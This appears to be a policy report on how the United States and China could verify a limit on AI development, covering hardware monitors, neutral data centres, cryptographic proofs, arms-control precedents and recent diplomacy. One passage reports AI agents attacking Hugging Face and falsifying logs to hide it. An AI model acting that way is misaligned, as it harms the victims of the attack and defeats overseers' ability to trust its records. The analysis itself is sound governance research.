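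Monitors could also estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to servers around the world. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The monitor would learn which region the chip was in, but not which building. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its replies, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

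### Devices that watch the chips

Monitoring functions built into chips could in principle give the fullest view of how a state uses those chips, but they also require the most trust. The United States and China would each have to believe that chips made by the other contained no hidden functions. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Even if the two sides agreed on a design, new chips would take several years to replace enough of the old ones.

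Separate devices can be much simpler, so both governments could inspect them or build them together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. For every record that passes, it computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its contents.

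The monitor receives only the hashes. An optical splitter on the monitor's cable gives the inspected state a copy of everything the monitor receives, so neither side has to trust the other's processor. Later, the monitor picks some hashes at random and requests the original records. The records go to a secure facility, where computers check them against the declared work. If a state has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified record.

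The design reveals very little but leaves much unchecked. It monitors only traffic in and out of the data centre, so it would not detect a secret training run inside. It aims to stop the results from leaving over the network, and works only if someone also guards against their leaving the building by other routes. The inspected state would have to store all the traffic in case it was checked, and that archive would be a valuable target for theft. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

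Another proposal would make some data centres unsuitable for large training runs. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model for customers exchange much less. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with one another but restrict their connections to the rest of the site. They would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough. However, the operator could no longer switch those chips to large training runs, and better methods of training over slow connections could weaken the limit.

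### A data centre that both sides trust

Someone still has to compare the hashes with the real records, which may include a company's model and training data. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that the two states would build, guard and inspect together. The inspected state would send its records there in encrypted form. Software that both sides had approved would confirm that the records matched the hashes, rerun or test some of the work, and report only whether the work complied with the agreement.

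The monitor's tests could stay secret as well. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

In return for this privacy, the inspected state would send its most valuable secrets to a facility its rival had helped build. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The two governments would also have to agree on where to put it and what would happen to the equipment if one of them left the treaty.

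A state will probably be more willing to hand over records some months after a training run, when they are less valuable. But by then the developer may have finished and copied the model, and Daley points out that the records would reach the other side too late to serve as a warning.

### Proofs without inspectors

Cryptographic proofs would disclose the least. A developer first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes its data and model without revealing them. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a proof for each step of training can then show that the step used the committed data and updated the model correctly, and software can combine these proofs into one certificate. Another kind of proof takes less computation but shows only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose.

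The obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs require. Researchers have produced them for small models, but for everyday use of the largest ones, *Beyond Training* (2026) puts the extra computing and delay orders of magnitude above what would be commercially viable.

Even a perfect cryptographic proof that took no resources to produce would not be enough for the agreement between the United States and China. It would show that a declared run matched the developer's description, but a state that wanted to cheat would not declare the run. Someone would still have to count chips and look for hidden data centres, so cryptography cannot remove the need for more intrusive methods.

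### What is feasible now

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread training across many small sites and that intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. But they expect verification of rules for AI in weapons to remain limited even after those five years.

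Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research before they can be used. Exceptions include inspection and a monitoring processor attached to existing chips, which engineers could probably design and test in under two years. Scher and Thiergart also assume "substantial political will", so their report describes what determined governments could do and isn't evidence that governments will want to do it. The Oxford report likewise says that its optimistic predictions require political will.

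Baker and colleagues reach similar conclusions. They expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, but they think that interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work could start with little preparation. These methods could also expose sensitive information, since an engineer who can report a secret run can also describe how the company trains its models. The agreement among the three reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and RAND reports.

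Scher and Thiergart are hopeful partly because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But this means that governments would have to reveal the most if they wanted an agreement soon. After a sudden AI disaster, for example, they would have to rely on inspectors and interviews because the methods that reveal less would not be ready.

### Between missile silos and biotechnology

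Some technologies are much easier to put under inspection than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to two features. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely a monitor has to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else a monitor will see. They applied this explanation to 24 weapons technologies.

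| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Possible with limited inspection or none: warships, aircraft |
| Military use hard to recognise | Possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons |

Missiles were not always easy to tell from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, and in 1964 the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles became easier to distinguish mainly because they looked different from space rockets and stood at different sites, though they accept that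 better satellites helped each side to monitor the other.

Satellites and other spacecraft became harder to inspect over the same period. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify and that the necessary inspections could expose too much about other American activities in space.

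Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and both armies and companies will use AI for many tasks. Their prediction is an extrapolation, since their 24 cases exclude both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only support weapons. It also concerns limits on military AI, whereas the agreement between the United States and China would cover every large training run, so the monitor would not have to decide whether a model was military.

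Daley places large data centres between missile silos and biotechnology, and this seems right. Like a silo, a data centre with thousands of advanced chips is a large, fixed installation. It needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and few companies can make the chips. A biological weapons programme can use the same fermenter that makes beer or vaccines, so there may be little to see from outside. But finding out what a known data centre is used for is more like monitoring biotechnology, because one building may hold a company's products, a university's research and an intelligence agency's files.

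Governments can influence which comparison fits better. If they put military computing in separate buildings, inspectors could visit commercial sites without learning much about the armed forces, though the military sites would still need some form of monitoring. Technical change may work in the other direction, because monitors will learn less from observing large training runs if developers can train a model across many small sites or improve it by giving it more computing time when it answers questions.

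### Whether better monitoring helps

Daley argues that the problem could grow as monitoring improves, because the software that finds a secret training run can also find other secrets in the same data.

Suppose that hourly power records let a monitor detect 40 per cent of secret training runs. New software raises this to 80 per cent, but also reveals when a company is testing its next model. The inspected state therefore replaces the hourly records with monthly totals, from which even the new software detects only 30 per cent of secret runs, fewer than the monitor caught before. Politicians in the rival state who dislike the treaty point to the 70 per cent that go undetected and demand more access, which makes the inspected state still more worried about spying. The inspected state also has to consider what future software might reveal from records its rival has kept.

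Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools let the United States and China check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. The hourly records in the example would never leave the inspected state's control. Software that both sides had examined would read them and report only whether there had been a violation. The state would then have much less reason to withhold the detailed records, and the monitor could benefit from the better software.

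Harack's main evidence is a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation without showing one another the data. The trial relied on a family of techniques that includes confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data secret even from the people who operate it. The organisations all wanted the trial to succeed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* adds that the technology is currently better suited to checking a single chip than a full training run.

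Harack concedes that confidential computing may not withstand a determined attack by a power such as the United States or China. It may be good enough for commercial models, but the treaty would have to protect state secrets from one of those two governments. For state secrets, his claim depends on something like the neutral data centre, which is still a proposal.

Some disclosure would remain even if the neutral data centre worked perfectly. The rival would learn from each advance declaration that a large run was about to start, since that is the purpose of the agreement. A long series of simple compliance reports could also reveal how often a company trained new models. The software could examine only the records it received, so the search for undeclared sites would continue outside the system.

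Daley argues that better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement, but he supports this with examples from arms control history and none from AI. That history also includes the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory, which made inspection more acceptable because it revealed so little. His argument is strongest for tools that extract more from data a rival already holds, such as AI analysis of satellite images, and weaker for tools that limit what the rival receives.

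Daley wants more tools of the second kind. He asks for monitoring that lets the inspected state verify what the other side collected, kept and passed on, and he cites research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He and Harack therefore disagree more about how much such tools could achieve against a hostile government than about what to build.

Joint tests could help settle that, and they could begin before any treaty talks. Daley cites the precedent of a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments adopted many of their ideas in the 1996 test ban treaty. Work on AI would have to move much faster, and the two governments would have to report the flaws they found. An intelligence agency that discovered a way into the other side's data might prefer to say nothing and wait for the system to go into use.

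## Which mechanisms could bring states to accept AI verification

Joint tests of monitoring tools help only if governments want an agreement that needs monitoring, and they have shown little sign of that. None of the main AI agreements that governments had made by late November 2026 lets one state check another's AI development. Social pressure, rewards and domestic campaigning play some part in AI diplomacy, but they mainly affect companies or states that train few advanced models. Reciprocity suits the United States and China better, but so far they have used it only to exchange information.

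### A treaty that governments sign but don't ratify

The Council of Europe's convention on AI commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026 (Council of Europe 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

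The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Governments gain some reputation as soon as they sign, before the treaty's institutions have been set up. Ratification would create a conference of the parties, which could interpret the treaty and follow how members carry it out but could not punish anyone. Jimoh thinks governments may be wary of a forum that could narrow their choices while competitors stay outside. He also attributes the delay to the time parliaments and ministries take. The ICCPR took ten years to enter into force, so two years without enough ratifications is only weak evidence of reluctance.

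The order of signatures is only weak evidence of acculturation. Nine states signed on the first day, in September 2024, and Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia and Albania followed one by one up to June 2026. These four are all candidates for EU membership, as are three other signatories, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. A government that wants to join the EU has reason to sign what the EU signs, whatever its neighbours do.

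The EU's own ratification required little change. It declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which it had already adopted, so this is the kind of shallow commitment that Downs and colleagues warned about. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects exemptions, including one for most private-sector activity, to limit the convention's effect. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. A data centre that trained models for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the convention even if every signatory ratified it.

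### Reports from AI companies

Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023, companies rather than governments submit reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the reports but, according to its guidance, does not review or verify them.

Most of the leading American developers have reported under the scheme. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both 2025 and 2026, Amazon reported in 2025, and OECD (2025) lists Google among the companies in the first round. Meta and xAI had not reported by 19 November 2026. By that date, the list contained 25 reports from 2025 and another 35 from 2026. Many of the newcomers are small firms that use AI rather than build it. The French developer Mistral AI was among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report when the OECD (2026) launched a new version of the framework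 in May, but its report had not appeared by 19 November.

No Chinese developer has reported under the HAIP framework. To take part, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a company must be based in a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a place that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups, so its companies are apparently ineligible.

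The first reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and answered up to 39 open questions. They were hard to compare because some described a whole company and others mixed company policy with details of particular models. *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that a company could describe how it manages risk without naming any risk it faces. The new version of the questionnaire should help, since it has more structured questions, a separate set for model developers, and coverage of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

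Social pressure works best when outsiders can see who is lagging. University of Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but companies they interviewed objected, according to Bogen and colleagues. No body like the Committee against Torture examines the reports either, so Creamer and Simmons's finding about repeated reviews gives no reason to expect much from the reports. Some companies found reporting useful internally because it made departments coordinate, which resembles the learning that Creamer and Simmons describe inside ministries.

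### Imitation when two states matter most

The Hiroshima process has a supporters' group of 57 countries and one region. In human rights, a group of that size would be an achievement, because each country that improves its prisons helps its own prisoners whether or not others follow. A limit on AI development depends more on which states join. If 190 states opened their data centres to inspectors but the United States and China did not, the inspectors would miss most of the training the limit was meant to cover.

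Goodman and Jinks expect a state to feel more pressure to conform when the group is larger and matters more to it. The two leading AI states have only each other as peers in AI, and neither has set an example that the other could follow. The United States also stayed away from its UN human rights review, which showed that it can tolerate being the only absentee.

China may care more about the opinion of other governments, at least on AI. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. If the countries it courts accepted a UN review of large data centres, Beijing might find it awkward to refuse. But it could answer that it will accept more review when its rival does, as Egypt does about Israel and the Additional Protocol.

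Persuasion would require convincing only a few people in each capital. But convincing them that advanced AI is dangerous may not be enough, because an official can believe this and still conclude that his own country should build it first.

### Chips as leverage over other states

Stronger states can offer AI chips to states that accept review, because so few companies make them. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American firms dominate the market for the chips' memory.

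This would persuade a third state if it meets the condition for linkage, (p − q)(R − A) > C. Suppose that the chips are worth 100 to a government, that it expects a 90 per cent chance of getting them if it admits inspectors, and that it loses 30 by admitting them. These figures, like the others in the table, are hypothetical.

| Situation | Value of the best alternative | Chance of chips without inspection | Gain from accepting | Accepts? |
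|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few other suppliers | 20 | 10% | 64 | Yes |
| China sells good substitutes | 70 | 10% | 24 | No |
| The supplier sells to almost everyone anyway | 20 | 70% | 16 | No |
| The United States and China set the same condition | 5 | 10% | 76 | Yes |

China already offers an alternative. In July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). These partnerships may have little substance, and Chinese chips may not match American ones, but even a mediocre substitute reduces Washington's leverage over a government that dislikes inspectors.

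American officials have so far used export controls to keep China behind. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Third countries that host such data centres may have to watch their customers more closely as a result. No one has offered to lift the controls in exchange for verification, so p − q is close to zero for Beijing.

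A better offer might not work on China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China may buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence but has ordered few because it is building its own supply. He also thinks that the Chinese chip industry is "probably many years behind". If he is right, the best American chips would be a large reward, but selling them would give China the means to catch up, and inspections would have to be very effective to make up for that.

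Nobody has comparable leverage over the United States. It depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on American protection, so they could hardly threaten to cut off access until it admitted inspectors.

### A coalition with rewards and penalties

MIRI's technical governance team proposes that the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, found a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until someone can show how to build it safely. Members would gather their advanced chips into monitored clusters. Auditors would work inside selected organisations and interview researchers, and members could demand an inspection at 24 hours' notice if they had credible grounds for concern.

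States that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. Richer members would help poorer ones with technology and monitoring costs, which MIRI expects to deter small countries most. States that stayed out would get no chips or chip-making equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. A state that still pursued superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

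In theory, the plan handles third states well. If both leaders demand the same inspections, a government can't get easier terms by switching from one to the other, as in the last row of the table. This resembles the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman see behind the nuclear non-proliferation system. The coalition's advantage would also grow over time, because chips outside it would wear out and become outdated. But MIRI concedes that better algorithms could gradually reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

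But under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers kept their own weapons and asked others to go without. MIRI's plan would require the United States and China to stop work towards superintelligence first and admit each other's inspectors, so it can't explain why they would join. It assumes that both already fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. A member that left would have to spend a year helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and it is hard to see who could make the United States or China do that.

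MIRI presents North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat holdouts, but neither is very encouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons under heavy sanctions, and inspectors lost access to Iran's main nuclear sites after Israel and the United States attacked. Attacking a data centre may destroy it, but also gives the government that owned it a strong reason to hide the next one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

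The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024, then went more than two years without another round (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. At that stage, American officials spoke of a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Such a protocol is easy for rivals to agree on because neither has to limit itself.

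At their Washington summit in September, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed both steps and said it respected the American wording. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

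In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The American broadcaster VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military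 Situations* (2026). Xi's reported words are broader than Bessent's and commit China to less.

Neither government has described any of these understandings as including verification. The dialogue and the incident channel do not limit what either country may build, so an inspector would have nothing to check. The Shenzhen understanding does set a limit, but the proof of compliance would be in command records that no army would willingly show its rival. Even those records might not prove compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations, and a log would still show that an officer had approved the attack.

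The incident channel relies on each rival government to report its own country's AI incidents to the other. The China analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government must first require AI companies to report serious incidents to it, and the two must then agree on a threshold for sharing them with each other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models did something similar in July 2026, when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it.

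A government would find it risky to conceal that kind of incident, because the victims abroad may trace it. It could much more easily hide a model's misbehavior inside a laboratory. The channel might therefore build a small record of honesty about incidents that both sides can see, which would help in later talks, but it would reveal little about those that stay inside a laboratory. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both governments protect the sensitive information that passes through it, so the transparency-security trade-off applies to a telephone line too.

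Both governments would need a stronger reason to go further. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations allow, because China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent says Beijing wants to discuss guardrails because the United States leads. Cold War history suggests an American lead would not be enough, since Moscow rejected a missile freeze in 1964, when it was behind, and accepted limits in 1972, when the two forces were closer to equal. China has a similar reason to refuse any cap that preserves an American lead, and American officials show no interest in a cap that would end it.

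### Domestic politics

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In Shenzhen he said that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Back in Washington, he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China, and he told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. These statements are all consistent with light rules enforced by American officials, but not with foreign inspectors in American data centres.

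Members of Congress disagree more sharply. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that people might lose control to far more capable machines and that developers would have to leave their "default path". Republicans with influence over foreign policy see AI as a contest with China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI race, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

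Although neither Ansari nor Wang asked for verification, a government that adopted Ansari's demands would soon need it, because her opponents would ask how anyone could know that China had paused too. The people who most fear China would then have the strongest reason to insist on inspectors there, but they would probably also object most to admitting inspectors in return.

Lock-in could matter if an administration that favoured limits on AI feared that its successor would drop them. An American president would need more than a signature to bind a successor, though. Trump could leave the Iranian nuclear deal easily because it was never a treaty, which would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

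China has fewer domestic pressures that could lead it to accept verification, because its courts and legislature don't constrain its leaders and campaigners can't use a treaty against them. Hathaway's argument implies that Beijing could therefore sign an agreement without facing much enforcement at home, while Washington's own courts and opposition would hold it to the text. American senators would probably notice this difference, which is a good reason to want the two states to inspect each other rather than rely on each to enforce the agreement domestically.

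### Why a company's consent is not enough

American AI companies have accepted some outside scrutiny. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Their audits could produce better information than the Hiroshima reports because someone other than the company would examine the evidence.

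The accord would not give China any assurance. An American company's auditor has no duty to tell Beijing anything, and the American government could stop a company from showing its models to a foreign inspector even if the company were willing. A company also cannot give inspectors access to a military or intelligence data centre that it does not own. And because the accord is voluntary, a signatory can leave it without breaking a promise between states.

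When a government ratifies a treaty with inspections, it has to make its companies admit the inspectors, including companies that never volunteered. It is also accountable to the other parties for what happens on all its territory.

Companies can still make that consent easier to obtain, as the American chemical industry did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly to avoid losing sales. AI companies don't face such a loss today. Chatham House, a London research institute, expects them to resist verification because competition rewards secrecy and speed. Audits might weaken that resistance by showing that an outsider can examine a training run without leaking its details. They would also train people to do this work, and governments have few who can. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it set aside £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the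 major laboratories spend in a week.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Chatham House argues that a lasting system of AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become more politically damaging than cooperating. Until then, in its view, the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through an international agreement because it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept terms that give outsiders access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods.

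An agreement could benefit Washington mainly by restraining Chinese developers, which American law can't do. Proposals such as the neutral data centre are meant to let China accept verification without handing over its model weights, though nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government. States can also change their position, as the Soviet Union did when it accepted inspections after refusing them for decades.

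Earlier crises give the argument mixed support. The Gulf War led to the Additional Protocol, but only six years later and only for states that chose to accept it. The Cuban missile crisis made both superpowers more anxious for agreements, but the test ban they signed the following year did not cover underground tests, where verification required inspections. A crisis may therefore lead states to accept a limit without accepting inspections.

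Some crises have led states to refuse inspections they had previously accepted. Russia refused to resume American inspections after it invaded Ukraine, and Iran shut inspectors out of its main sites after it was bombed. In both cases the danger came from the state that wanted to inspect, or from its allies. An AI accident that frightened Washington and Beijing equally would be more promising for verification than an AI attack that one of them blamed on the other, though it might be hard to tell the two apart in the first weeks.

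Other agreements came about without a disaster. Argentina and Brazil built their mutual inspections over a decade. The INF Treaty followed a change of Soviet leadership, which fits Vaynman's argument about political upheaval better than Chatham House's argument about crisis. A new leader in either capital could matter as much for AI verification as an accident would.

The incidents of 2026 are a small test of the crisis argument. The Hugging Face attack came after the two governments had agreed to talk but before they agreed on the incident channel, so it did not start the dialogue, though it may have helped shape the channel. It did not lead to verification. A much worse incident might, but governments in a hurry would have only the most revealing verification methods ready to use.

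### Reports instead of inspectors

Wan and colleagues expect AI to face only reporting duties and checks that begin when a developer passes some threshold, because deep access to models and training data would be much harder to implement and justify. They allow that strong political pressure could lead to more.

For the next few years this is probably right. Governments have accepted reporting most readily, and both the incident channel and the Hiroshima framework rely on it. But human rights reports arrive late, autocracies admit little in them, and the best results come where campaigners and journalists can contradict the government. American developers have critics of that kind, including their own staff. Chinese developers would have far fewer, so an exchange of reports would leave Washington knowing less than Beijing about the other country's developers.

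The Uppsala view is less convincing as a prediction about a binding limit on development. Wan and colleagues attribute the deepest access in arms control to the equal position of the two superpowers, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.8 on their scale, only five points below the INF Treaty, and Iran had no right to inspect anyone. Iran accepted that access because of a large reward and heavy sanctions, though the access did not last. The United States and China are much closer to equals, the condition Wan and colleagues consider most favourable, but there is no limit that both want.

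If states ever agree to AI verification, what triggers an inspection may matter as much as how much access inspectors get. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors routinely visit chemical plants, but no party is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, which amounts to an accusation. If visits followed automatically when a data centre passed a certain size, no state would have to accuse another or explain why it had asked for an inspection.
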